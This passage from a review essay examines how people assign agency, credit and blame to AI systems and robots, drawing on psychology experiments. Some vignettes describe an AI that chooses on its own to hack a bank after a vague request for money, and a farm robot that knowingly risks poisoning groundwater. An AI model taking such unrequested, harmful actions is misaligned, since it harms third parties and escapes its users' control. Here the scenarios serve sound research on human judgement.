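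The other explanation is that people blame in order to make an example of someone. Publicly unplugging a guilty robot won't deter other robots, so people blame a human whose punishment can warn other humans. If so, people should be less forgiving of a machine when they believe other machines will learn from its punishment. This is a reasonable explanation of why people are lenient toward the robot after harm, but it does little to explain why they blame it so much when there was no harm, since they then have less reason to make an example of anyone.

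Longin and colleagues explain the results of both experiments by saying that people set a high standard for treating something as a moral agent after harm, and a lower one when nothing bad has happened. In Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, Bahrami suggests that this makes it easier to credit a non-human system than to blame it. The risk of blaming wrongly may be one reason. *Who is responsible?* (2025) notes that people spread responsibility for good events more widely than responsibility for bad ones, perhaps because wrongful blame can have serious social consequences and praise has few.

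If this explanation is right, people should give generous credit to everything that helped, without taking much away from the human. That is roughly what happened to Alex. People should also give some credit to fog lights that helped a driver stop in time, which would be easy to test. The explanation fits the farm less well, because nobody praised Jarvis. To explain that case, we have to assume that relaxed standards make people quicker to blame a machine as well as to praise it.

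Longin and colleagues also mention the possibility that people see no intention in the assistant and that this matters more for blame than for praise. If so, an assistant that appeared to choose its advice deliberately should receive more blame after a crash, and the difference between credit and blame should shrink.

### Evidence from other experiments

Later studies have mostly tested parts of this view. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the human's and the AI's roles in one of their stories, participants rated the human's blame at 94 out of 100 and the AI's at 25. The researchers connect their results with Stuart and Kneer's finding that people blame a machine less than a human for the same decision. But these stories have no good outcome for comparison.

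*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. When a team made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear who was responsible, people assigned more responsibility to the human if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human. They did this even when they imagined themselves as the human in the team and could easily have blamed the machine. The researchers attribute this to perceived autonomy, because people assume that the human in such a team had the discretion. If so, the human should also get more of the credit when the team succeeds, which would count against the view that people are generous to AI after good outcomes. The results also seem consistent with people looking for a person to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Repeating the studies with successful teams would help decide between the two explanations.

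*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), an experiment with real money, fits this view less well. Participants could delegate a task to either a human or a machine, and the outcome affected someone else. Delegators lost no recognition for good outcomes, whether the human or the machine had produced them. They escaped some of the blame for bad outcomes caused by the machine, but not for those caused by the human.

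The first result is compatible with the car experiment, since a machine may earn credit without reducing anyone else's. The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people look for a human to hold responsible. The person who had chosen to use the machine was an obvious candidate, yet people judged that person more leniently.

Research on self-driving cars is also divided. Stuart and Kneer cite Hong (2020), who found that people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and that the difference grew as the harm increased. This is nearly the opposite of the inverse outcome effect. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes two other experiments that conflict. In one, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, while in the other they blamed automated drivers more in all the situations tested.

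The disagreement may come from the machine's role. Hong's AI was driving, whereas Alex's assistant only gave a warning, and a machine that steers into another car has done something that deserves blame. But this cannot explain the result for Jarvis, which ran the potato fields and chose the fertilizer.

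## The view that people assign agency to protect themselves

Participants in the car and farm experiments judged strangers and had nothing to lose by any answer. People who use an AI system for their own work do have something to lose, because how they explain a failure reflects on them too. According to this view, the direction of the shift depends on whose success or failure it is. Users describe the system as a tool that they used well after a good result, but say that the system did it after a bad one.

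This is an application of self-serving bias, the tendency to claim successes for oneself and assign failures to something else. Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026), in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, apply it to chatbots. They argue that people go on thinking of themselves as the main creators of work that they have largely delegated. Their paper has no new data on this, though, and it deals only with how users see their own work. (How other people divide credit and blame for such work is a matter for a later section.)

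The view predicts more about causal responsibility than about agency. A student who complains that the spellchecker ruined her essay doesn't have to think it chose anything, because a faulty tool excuses her as well as a disobedient assistant would. To support a claim about agency, researchers would have to show that people see more intention or choice in a machine after their own failures than after their own successes, and very few have measured this.

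### Computers as scapegoats

*Are Computers Scapegoats?* (Moon and Nass, 1998) examined when users blame computers for failures and when they credit them for successes. The self-serving bias weakened when the computer's personality seemed similar to the user's. *Don't Blame the Computer* (Moon, 2003) found that it also weakened when users had disclosed personal information to the computer.

These findings complicate the idea that more humanlike machines make better scapegoats. Users were more generous to a computer they had some kind of relationship with, much as they might be to a friend.

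Autonomy seems to have the opposite effect. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* (2004) reports more self-serving bias among users of more autonomous interface agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. That makes sense if people need a believable excuse, because a program that sorts someone's email by itself is easier to blame than one that waits for every instruction.

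### Winning and losing with an app

Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, came closest to measuring the shift in agency itself. They encouraged 31 students to think of a navigation app as an intelligent teammate, then sent them out to find three hidden treasures using the app. When the students came back, the researchers gave each a report ranking them either first or 68th out of 74 players. The rankings were random, so they didn't depend on how well the app had worked.

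The students then rated, from 1 to 7, whether "the app deliberately acted in the given way" and whether they had felt in control of the game. Neither rating differed significantly between winners and losers. The difference in perceived control was close to significant (p = .06), and the researchers read it as a hint of self-serving bias. The difference in the app's perceived intention was further from significance (p = .15).

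Jia and colleagues had also asked the students how sociable they were, and the results differed with their answers. Less sociable students claimed more control after winning than after losing, as the view predicts. But they also saw less intention in the app after losing (p = .058), the opposite of what it predicts. The researchers suggest that these students regarded the collaboration as dysfunctional and denied that either party had much agency. The outcome made little difference among more sociable students, who generally saw more intention in the app.

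A subgroup of 31 people, each of whom answered one question about the app and one about themselves, provides only weak evidence. The researchers also point out that losing a treasure hunt matters very little, so the students may have felt no need for an excuse. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that the students who lost saw the app as more of an agent.

### Losing to a machine

A person can also fail because a machine is better than they are. Yokoi and Nakayachi have run two sets of experiments on people who lost to an AI. In the first set, participants played logic games rigged against them. Everyone played against a computer program, but the researchers told about half that their opponent was another person. The losers then rated how much the result was due to their own ability, their own effort, their opponent's ability and luck.

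In the first two experiments, Japanese participants attributed their loss mostly to their own lack of ability. In the third, American participants rated the opponent's ability as the most important cause, but still rated their own ability above luck and effort. Whether people thought they had lost to an AI or to a human made no significant difference in any of the three experiments. The researchers excluded many participants who answered carelessly, worked out how to win or saw through the deception, leaving 311 of 788 in the second experiment and 125 of 500 in the third.

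The second set, with 571 and 564 participants, used games in which luck also mattered. The losers blamed luck more than anyone's ability or effort, again whether they believed the opponent was an AI or a human. In *When people's jobs are replaced by artificial intelligence* (Yokoi, 2024), people who lost their role in an experimental game to an AI attributed the loss to their own ability and the AI's, as people who lost the logic games had done. People who lost their role to a human responded the same way.

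None of this looks like scapegoating, but an opponent is a poor scapegoat because a loser can't reasonably blame a chess program for winning. The loser can call the program brilliant, since there is no shame in losing to a brilliant player. Self-protection could therefore make people attribute more ability to a machine that beats them. The Americans' answers fit this idea, but without a group of winners to compare them with, they could equally be an accurate description of a game that depended on skill.

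### Accepting blame for an AI teammate

The main evidence against the view comes from four studies by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*. Participants read about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing bank loans. The team was either a human and an AI system or two humans. Depending on the study, it had discriminated against applicants, lent people more than they could repay or, in one mild version, put the wrong numbers on files. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that one particular human (themselves, "Employee 1" or "Jo") was fully responsible.

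| Study | Participants | Person rated | AI teammate | Human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | +7.0 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Employee 1 | 64.6 | 51.4 | +13.2 |
| 2, minor harm | | Employee 1 | 65.0 | 53.8 | +11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | +10.4 |
| 4, another person | 601 in both versions | Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | +9.0 |
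| 4, oneself | | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | +10.3 |

In every comparison, people held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points. (The paper gives the largest difference as both 13.17 and 14.17, and 13.17 fits its other statistics better.) The researchers did not preregister the studies, which matters most for the first, where the difference was only just significant (p = .036). The others found larger differences in the same direction, with p-values below .001.

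In the researchers' fourth study, participants with an AI teammate rated themselves 8.5 points less responsible than others rated Jo, a stranger, in the same situation. With a human teammate the gap was 9.8 points, which was not significantly different (interaction p = .716). This suggests that an AI teammate raised the human's share of the responsibility without removing the tendency to protect oneself, a more modest result than the researchers' conclusion that the effect is strong enough to overcome self-serving bias. In the first study, people with an AI teammate accepted slightly less than half the responsibility.

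To explain the effect, the researchers asked participants in the second study which team member had more autonomy. On a similar 100-point scale, the human scored about 71 with an AI teammate and 53 with a human one. Averaged over both levels of harm, participants assigned the human 12.2 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, and the difference in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points. This fits the researchers' explanation that people assume the human had the discretion. However, participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, and may have made the second answer fit the first. An experiment that varied the AI's authority would be a better test.

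Perceived mind, by contrast, did not explain the effect. In the fourth study, participants rated how well the teammate could tell right from wrong, understand how others feel, remember things and make plans. They gave the AI about 3.6 out of 7 and the human colleague between 4.6 and 5.0, but these ratings did not significantly predict how they divided responsibility (p = .168). The survey by Gray and colleagues classed all four abilities as agency. People can apparently think an AI is fairly capable of planning and still hold the human responsible, because they doubt the AI was free to act on its own plans.

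However, the comparison between the two explanations is a little unfair. Participants rated both autonomy and responsibility on scales that compared one team member with the other, but they rated the teammate's mind by itself. Questions in the same format tend to produce similar answers. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* also provides contrary evidence, since people who perceived more mind in an AI blamed it more. In one of its scenarios, an AI shows violent videos to a three-year-old, so readers know that the AI did the harm. Mind may matter more when the AI is clearly the one that acted.

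Every loan team made a mistake, so the studies cannot show whether people assign responsibility differently after a success. A participant who accepts 56 points of responsibility for a mistake might claim 80 for a success, which would be clear self-serving bias. The studies show that people don't automatically use an AI as a scapegoat, which is a problem for the view, but they do not test its central claim about success and failure.

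### Visible causes, team framing and stakes

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) helps show how large the bias is when people share a task with each other. It compared pairs of language-model agents with 764 people who had played the same game in pairs. Each player chose one of nine locations, and bolder choices offered a larger reward but a higher risk of capture by a predator. The pair foraged at the midpoint between their two choices and shared the result equally. After each round, players rated their own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1.

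Humans in the foraging game claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures, or about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The gap for the language-model agents was 0.031. The human gap is similar in size to the differences in the loan studies, so an AI teammate could plausibly cancel out most of an ordinary self-serving bias. The comparison is rough because the foraging gap is between outcomes, while the loan differences are between teammates, and because no human in the foraging game had a machine partner.

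Nearly all of the human bias came from rounds in which one player had been more cautious than the other. The cautious player claimed 47% of the credit after a success but accepted only 30% of the blame after a capture. When both had chosen the same location, the gap between credit and blame was less than 3 points. People hardly shifted blame unless their partner had visibly taken the bigger risk.

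This suggests one reason why the loan studies found so little scapegoating. Participants knew nothing about what the AI had done, so they had no specific act to blame it for. If they had been told that the AI recommended the bad loans and the human approved them, they would have had more grounds for blaming the AI to protect themselves.

But uncertainty can also help people excuse themselves. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues gave people a task in which rewards depended sometimes on skill and sometimes on chance. Participants consistently attributed their successes to skill and their failures to chance. In Yokoi and Nakayachi's work, participants who lost also blamed luck when the game involved chance. The difference may be that luck is a believable excuse whenever chance plays a part, whereas blaming a teammate means accusing it of something.

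Team framing is another possible explanation. The loan studies introduced the AI as a member of a team, and Jia and colleagues encouraged students to think of the app in the same way. Neither found that people readily blamed the machine for failure, which fits the evidence that feeling close to a computer weakens the bias. Calling an AI a teammate may discourage people from blaming it, or remind them that human teammates have duties of their own. However, the loan studies compared an AI teammate with a human teammate, not with an AI described only as a tool. The effect of the word "team" is a guess until someone tests the same AI in the same scenario under both descriptions.

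The third possibility is that people in the loan studies took responsibility because doing so had no consequences for them. They imagined a mistake at a bank where they did not work. A real loan officer might lose her job, so she would have good reason to blame the software, especially since experiments on delegation have found that observers excuse people for bad outcomes that a machine produced.

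In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 48 Japanese participants who each played a bargaining game for real money against a human, a small robot and a computer. In each round, both players chose either to ask for more or to give way. If only one asked for more, that player won 100 yen and the other won 20. If both asked for more, they each lost 10. The researchers falsely told participants that earlier players had earned 500 yen on average, and had the opponents choose in a random order that left every participant below that figure.

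Participants still blamed themselves more than the machines. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated themselves at 4.67 and the robot at 3.42 as the cause of the disappointing result. With the computer, the ratings were 4.35 and 3.42. Against the human opponent, they rated themselves and their opponent almost equally (4.13 and 4.08). So they blamed the machines less than another person, even with some of their own money at stake.

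Two things limit how widely this result applies. The sums were worth only a few dollars. Kawai and colleagues also note that Japanese people tend to attribute failures to themselves, so participants elsewhere might have blamed the robot more.

The study is more informative about agency, because participants rated each opponent's mental capacities before and after the game. Their average ratings of agency did not change significantly for any of the three opponents after the disappointing result. No group had a good result for comparison, so these ratings do not test the outcome effect either.

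Participants who rated the robot higher on agency after the game held it less responsible relative to themselves (r = −0.43). The researchers argue that people assume a capable robot is unlikely to cause a failure and conclude that the fault must be their own. But ratings of agency from before the game did not predict who got the blame, so participants may instead have first decided that the robot was at fault and then concluded that it wasn't very intelligent.

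Either way, the result fits poorly with the claim that people protect themselves by attributing agency to AI. In this game, the participants who passed the most responsibility to the robot thought it least able to plan and think. They seem to have blamed it the way people blame a bad tool.

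## The view that knowledge, control and role matter more than outcome

A fourth view is that people judge AI systems by fairly steady rules, asking what the system knew, how much control it had and what part it played. They treat the outcome mainly as evidence, so it changes their judgement only if it changes their answers to these questions. Someone who hears that a delivery robot has run into a child may conclude that it failed to detect her, or that it detected her and kept going. Only the second conclusion makes the robot look like an agent, even though the injury is the same in both cases. In the three views described earlier, the outcome affects judgement directly, by prompting a search for an agent, making people wary of blaming a machine or threatening their self-image.

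Carro and Lagnado interpret their results with Alicke's culpable control model (2000), which distinguishes three kinds of control: whether the agent chose its behaviour freely, how strongly and directly the behaviour caused the result, and whether the agent wanted and foresaw that result. An AI system that breaks into a bank because a user ordered it to has a lot of causal control but may seem to have had little choice.

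If this view is right, success or failure should not consistently raise or lower the agency people attribute to AI. A failure that looks like a choice should make a system seem more of an agent, and one that looks like a defect should make it seem less of one. When people already know all the relevant facts about the system's knowledge, control and role, the outcome should make no difference.

### One bank hack, five experiments

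Carro and Lagnado's experiments are the most detailed attempt to identify the rules. Every story ends in the hack, so the experiments don't test the effect of the outcome.

In the first experiment, 50 people read the version in which the user, Henry Brown, asks only for money and the AI decides on its own to hack. Participants rated the AI at 80.4 out of 100 for causality and Brown at 42.2. The gaps were similar for blame (78.4 and 45) and for how far each could have foreseen the losses (67.9 and 38.1). When participants explained their ratings, 26% of the responses mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

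The AI in this story both chose the crime and carried it out. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI chose. In one version Brown orders it to infiltrate the bank's accounts. In another he asks only for money, as before. In the third he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides to acquire money to gain influence. The AI's average blame was 47 when it followed the order and 74 when it chose the method. Choosing the goal as well made no measurable difference, with an average of 73.

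Ratings of foreseeability rose in the same way, from 52 when the AI obeyed to 69 when it chose the method, although it hacked the same accounts both times. People seem to infer what a system knew partly from what it chose, so knowledge and control don't affect their judgement independently. Only the version with the explicit order calls Brown "a malicious user", though, so his malice may account for some of the difference.

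The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a human who did the hacking. Comparing it with the second experiment shows how much blame humans and AI systems each receive for the same conduct.

| What the agent did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to hack the accounts after a vague request | 94 | 74 |
| Ordered the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
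| Asked for money without naming a method | 50 | 25 |

The ranking is almost the same in both columns, as one would expect if people apply the same rules to both. But the AI gets 20 to 40 points less blame for everything it does, and the gap is widest for carrying out an order. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to perceived autonomy, the apparent freedom to act otherwise. A person can refuse a criminal order, so obeying suggests that they share the intention, whereas an AI that obeys may seem to have been compelled. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure perceived control directly.

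The last two experiments added parties to the story. In the fourth, the AI's developer either found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, or skipped the tests. Participants gave the developer a lot of the blame (78 when it had tested the AI) and lowered their ratings of the user, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. The user's ratings fell most in the version where he asked only for money, even though he now also left the system unsupervised.

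In the fifth, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that executed it. When the user had asked only for money, the blame people assigned him fell from 50 to 28, although his actions were the same. A rule about what people know and control shouldn't depend on how many parts a machine has, so people apply these rules less consistently than the view implies.

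### What a robot has to understand

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) returned to the potato farm scenario and varied both the outcome and the robot's abilities. In every version, the robot, Jarvis, uses the fertilizer though it is aware of a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. Some of the 347 participants read that nobody was harmed, and others read that many people fell seriously ill.

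The simplest Jarvis has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more sophisticated Jarvis has all these concepts, can hold a conversation, and forms and tests hypotheses about what people are thinking (theory of mind). The most sophisticated version also develops something like emotions, for instance by learning to associate distress with a low battery.

With the other effects set aside, these abilities accounted for 35% of the variation in how far participants agreed that Jarvis knew it was putting people's health at risk, and 13% of the variation in blame. Participants rated the simplest robot lower on both, while their ratings of the other two did not differ reliably. The outcome had no significant overall effect on perceived knowledge (p = .905) or blame (p = .418).

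This is the best evidence for the view, because the researchers varied the outcome as well as the robot. It also shows that participants may not believe what an experimenter tells them a machine knows. All three robots were described as "aware" of the risk, but participants doubted that a robot with no concept of human health knew it was endangering anyone.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind is the threshold for blame. Their data don't establish this, because the more sophisticated robot gained theory of mind, language and the missing concepts all at once. The outcome also had some relevance, since its effect on perceived knowledge differed between the three robots (p = .009). Kneer and Stuart set this interaction aside because it accounted for only 3% of the variation, but the interaction behind their inverse outcome effect accounted for 4%. It seems inconsistent to treat one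 as astonishing and ignore the other.

### Seeming autonomous

Even a change of label can make a machine seem more autonomous. For *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short accident reports in which either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" injures someone. In one, the robot or machine is moving a metal rod that impales the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt at a car factory. The reports contained no information about what the device had sensed or decided.

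In the first study, 145 people rated the robots 0.27 points higher than the machines on agency and 0.29 points higher on blame, on scales from 1 to 7. A second study with 143 people found similar differences (0.30 and 0.35). Its participants also rated both kinds of device as having almost no capacity to feel, so sympathy is unlikely to explain the extra blame.

The effects are small, and the causal order is uncertain. Dawtry and Callan argue that the label raises perceived agency, which then raises blame, but they did not test whether blame instead raises perceived agency. One of their three blame questions also asked whether the device had caused the accident, so the scale mixes blame with causal responsibility.

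Their third study deals with both problems. Before reading about any accident, 282 people rated the agency of a military robot, which the researchers described as either more or less sophisticated in its sensors, planning and independence from human oversight. Participants then read about a raid in which the robot fired its machine gun and a civilian girl later died. The more sophisticated robot had scored higher on agency (4.24 against 3.15), and it now received more blame (3.53 against 2.95). The girl's death cannot have caused the difference in perceived agency, because participants rated agency before they read about the raid. They still blamed the commanding officer and the robot's operator more than the robot, and the robot's sophistication did not change how much they blamed either person.

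There is some evidence that autonomy also affects credit. Kawai and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006) in which people gave a robot more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour had not directly contributed to the result. This is hard to explain if people were carefully assessing the robot's role. They may instead treat autonomy as a general sign that a machine is responsible for whatever happens around it.

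*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) found that giving a machine more independence does not always change how people judge it. In its first experiment, 260 people read about a hospital AI that wrongly gave a patient low priority, with fatal results. Depending on the version, a nurse had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Responsibility ratings for the AI were effectively the same in all three versions, but ratings for the nurse, the IT staff and the hospital board differed significantly between the version where the nurse had no control and the other two.

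If people judged machines by how much control they had, the unsupervised AI should have received more responsibility. This may be because people care whether a machine chose what to do, and much less whether someone could have stopped it. The bank AI chose a crime that nobody had requested, while the hospital AI made a mistake in its assigned task, and made the same one under every arrangement.

### Failures that cost the same

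Van der Woerdt and Haselager show most clearly that equal failures can produce different judgements. They based their experiment on Weiner's (1995) theory that people see effort as within an agent's control and ability as outside it. For example, a student who fails a test after working hard gets sympathy, while one who went out partying gets little.

Sixty-three people watched videos of seven failures by Nao robots. In one, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Some participants saw the giraffe slip out of the robot's hands, and others saw the robot grasp it properly and throw it away. On scales from 1 to 5, participants gave robots that seemed to lack ability an average of 2.12 for agency and 1.55 for blame. Robots that seemed to lack effort averaged 2.80 for agency and 2.04 for blame.

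The giraffe misses the box either way, so the consequences of the failure cannot explain why people attribute more agency to the robot that looks wilful than to the one that looks clumsy. Even the wilful robots, however, scored below the midpoint for agency. Differences in the kind of failure people have seen could explain why they disagree about whether a system is an agent, even when the number of failures and the losses are the same. Researchers who test "failure" with a single story may therefore be testing only the kind of failure they happened to choose.

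The same reasoning should apply to success. A chess program gets the same result whether it wins because its opponent runs out of time or by making a brilliant sacrifice, but only the sacrifice suggests a plan. This is still a prediction, because the robots in these videos always failed.

However, much of this result may be due to unpredictability, which the first view emphasises, rather than to effort. A robot that throws a toy across the room is doing more than failing to try, and its behaviour is also more surprising. When van der Woerdt and Haselager adjusted for how predictable the robots seemed, the difference in agency shrank but remained significant (p = .038), and the difference in blame disappeared.

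People can also assign different amounts of blame for equally harmful failures depending on whether a norm was broken. *Who's to Blame? Blame Attribution in Autonomous Human-Machine Interactions* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each contributed independently to some harm. Participants blamed a party that had violated a norm more than one that had conformed, and the first two studies found no difference in this effect between humans and machines. In the third, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine.

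The researchers conclude that people hold autonomous machines to the same moral standards as humans. Carro and Lagnado's results don't support so strong a claim, since the AI that chose to hack a bank got 20 points less blame than a human who did the same. The two findings are compatible if breaking a norm adds about as much blame for a machine as for a person, but the machine starts from a lower level of blame.

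### When the facts are fixed and the outcome still matters

The book *How Humans Judge Machines* proposes a nearly opposite rule, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), the rule is based on more than 80 randomised experiments comparing reactions to humans and machines. In the statistical model described in the Scientific American article *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, judgements of machines depend almost entirely on the amount of harm, while judgements of humans depend on the combination of harm and perceived intention. People therefore judge machines more harshly than humans for accidents, because they don't excuse machines for having meant no harm.

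If that were generally true, a robot's knowledge should hardly matter, but it mattered a great deal in the original farm experiment. Stuart and Kneer found no significant difference between the robot, the human and the company in how much knowledge affected blame, though the result was close to significance (p = .058). Knowledge also accounted for 19% of the variation in how wrong the action seemed, while the outcome accounted for only 2%.

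The conflict may partly come from how the word "outcome" is used. Stories that involve more harm usually differ in other ways, such as how dangerous the action was to begin with. The two seasons on the farm differ only in the weather and its consequences, so they are a better test of whether the outcome itself matters.

That test is some evidence against the fourth view. Even participants who had read that Jarvis knew about the pollution blamed the robot less after people fell ill. A dry season is not evidence of what Jarvis knew when it spread the fertilizer, and if the illness suggested anything, it would be that the danger was easy to foresee. So although a defender of the view could say that participants inferred something from the illness, those who thought the robot knew less after the harm were not drawing a sensible inference.

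How serious this problem is depends on how much weight one gives a barely significant drop in blame. In Kneer and Stuart's version with a 20% risk, the outcome did not significantly affect how much people blamed the robot. The two experiments differ in how likely the pollution was and in how they describe the robot, so the second isn't an exact replication of the first. In both, however, blame depended much more on what people thought the robot knew, or could know, than on whether anyone was harmed. The view seems right about which factors matter most, but wrong if it says the outcome never matters in its own right.

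The car experiment by Longin and colleagues raises a different problem for this view. The driving assistant's knowledge and control were the same in both versions, so they can't explain the large gap between credit and blame. The assistant's role might explain it, if that role includes whether its advice worked. But then "role" partly means "outcome", and the view becomes almost impossible to refute.

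Researchers could avoid this by asking people about a system's knowledge, control and role before revealing how the story ends, then asking again afterwards. Dawtry and Callan came close in their military study, where participants rated the robot's agency before the raid. However, they did not repeat the question after the girl's death, and the story had no version in which she survived.

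## Why the experiments disagree

The experiments behind the four views measured different judgements, gave the AI different jobs and compared bad outcomes with different kinds of good ones. The table compares the main experiments.

| View | Experiment | What people rated | Good outcome | Did the AI act alone? | Did the judge have a stake? | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes suggest an agent | *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* | Whether a person was involved | Generous offer or won gamble | No AI was the suspected agent | Yes, money | More agency after a bad outcome |
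| | Ullman and colleagues | Intentionality | None; honest play against cheating | Yes | No | More intentionality after cheating |
| AI earns more credit than blame | Longin and colleagues | Responsibility | Crash avoided | No, it warned a driver | No | More responsibility after a good outcome |
| | Stuart and Kneer | Blame, knowledge | Nobody fell ill | Yes | No | Less blame for the robot after harm |
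| People protect themselves | Jia and colleagues | Whether the app acted deliberately | Ranked first | No, it guided a player | Yes, a ranking | No significant difference |
| | Nyilasy and colleagues | Share of responsibility | None | No, it had a human teammate | Imagined, in some versions | More responsibility for the human |
| | Kawai and colleagues | Agency, cause | None | Yes, as an opponent | Yes, small sums | No change in agency after a bad result |
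| Knowledge, control and role matter more | Carro and Lagnado | Causality, blame | None | Varied | No | More blame when the AI chose the crime |
| | Kneer and Stuart | Knowledge, blame | Nobody was harmed | Yes | No | No overall effect of the outcome |

Only four of the nine experiments compared a good outcome with a bad one for an AI that did the same thing both times: the car experiment, the treasure hunt and the two farm experiments. Even these four differed in what counted as a good outcome. The driving assistant helped avert a crash, the navigation app's user won a game, and the farm robots got lucky.

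### What separating the measures resolves

Some of the contradictions come from comparing answers to different questions. People who lost a gamble suspected that a person had interfered, while people who read about Alex held the assistant in his car more responsible when he avoided the crash than when he didn't. The same person could give both answers, because the gamblers were judging whether any agent was involved, while the readers already knew about the assistant and were judging how much it had contributed.

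The findings on the cheating robot and the farm robot are compatible for a similar reason. A robot that cheats by moving its ship out of the line of fire can seem more deliberate than one that plays fairly, and people might still blame it less than they would blame a man for doing the same thing.

Different measures can give different results even within one experiment. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's story ordered the AI to hack the bank, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI (p = .594), but they blamed the user nearly twice as much as the AI. A researcher who had asked only how likely the losses would have been without each of them would have reported that people treat the two alike.

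Experiments may disagree about whether people scapegoat machines partly because the machines had different jobs. In *The attribution of success when using navigation aids*, people who used satellite navigation tended to attribute both success and failure to the device, while people who used a map attributed both to skill. Self-serving bias would lead people to explain success and failure differently, but these explanations depended mainly on how much of the work the aid did. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* likewise found that credit and responsibility depended on the kind of support the program gave.

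### What remains

The two farm experiments still conflict, since harm lowered blame for the robot in the first and had no overall effect in the second. Differences between the stories may explain this, but the drop in the first experiment was barely significant and may have been a fluke, so an exact replication would help more than another explanation.

Hong's finding that blame for an AI driver grew with the harm still conflicts with the first farm experiment. The difference in setting may explain this. In their review of earlier work, Carro and Lagnado describe the evidence as mixed and dependent on context. Studies of self-driving cars found that people blamed the system more than the human, while a study in healthcare found that they blamed both about equally. Nobody has yet explained why blame would differ between roads, farms and hospitals.

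The experiments disagree much less on questions about the AI's mind. Whether Alex crashed made no significant difference to how strongly people saw the assistant as a tool. The treasure hunters did not see significantly more intention in the app after losing, and the outcome had no overall effect on what people thought the second farm robot knew. A moderate shift in perceived agency could still have gone unnoticed, because the treasure hunt was small and the estimated effect on the tool ratings, though close to zero, was imprecise (0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.72). Even so, the clearest outcome effects in this research are on ratings of responsibility, credit and blame, and people judge credit and blame by different standards even when no machine is involved.

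### How people blame and praise each other

*Asymmetric morality* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2019) tested whether people blame bad behaviour more than they praise equally good behaviour. The last three of its four studies used bad and good behaviours matched beforehand on how far from neutral people rated them. For example, people had rated setting fire to one's house for the insurance money 4.53 points below neutral, out of a possible 5, and paying a month's rent for a family facing eviction 4.53 points above it.

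Across seven samples, blame exceeded praise by an average of 0.34 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The difference was inconsistent and depended partly on the questionnaire. In the last study, people who answered only one kind of question averaged 5.84 out of 7 for blame and 5.10 for praise. Among people whose questions switched between blame, praise and intentionality, the difference was not significant. So two researchers could use the same stories but disagree about whether blame is stronger than praise because they asked the questions differently.

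Guglielmo and Malle found a larger and more consistent difference in how much blame and praise depend on a person's state of mind. In their third study, they asked participants about someone who merely thought about an act, wanted to do it or planned it.

| Average rating, on a scale ending at 5 | Thought about it | Wanted to | Planned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for a bad act | 1.20 | 1.88 | 2.51 |
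| Praise for a good act | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.58 |

Blame more than doubled from thinking about an act to planning it, whereas praise rose only slightly. Another 263 people then rated how committed each person seemed to the act and how likely they were to carry it out. These ratings rose at the same rate for good and bad acts. People with bad thoughts and plans seemed less committed overall than people with good ones, although bad plans had received more blame than good plans had received praise. Perceptions of someone's state of mind therefore could not explain the difference between blame and praise.

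*Which Matters More* (Li, Xiao and Sun, 2025) later added outcomes, using stories in which what a person intended did not always match what happened. In one, a woman sprays insecticide believing that her neighbour is either at home or out, and the neighbour is either poisoned or unaffected. In another, someone warns a skier about rubbish on the slope. In total, 623 people answered questions about blame and 628 about praise. Ratings of intention predicted blame much more strongly than ratings of outcome did (standardised coefficients of 0.70 and 0.26), but outcome predicted praise slightly more strongly than intention (0.51 and 0.44).

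The comparison has a weakness because such coefficients depend on how sharply the stories vary intention and outcome, and the blame and praise stories were different. A second study by Li and colleagues avoids this problem because it used the same stories to compare observers with people who imagined being the person affected. When observers judged the woman with the insecticide and a man who took his colleagues out for sushi, intention predicted blame better than the outcome did (0.62 against 0.35). When participants imagined being the neighbour or a colleague, the outcome predicted blame better (0.52 against 0.40). For praise, the outcome mattered more than intention from both perspectives.

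Most participants in the AI experiments were observers, so the results may understate how much an outcome affects people who suffer from it. This could also explain why experiments that gave participants a personal stake disagree with those that didn't.

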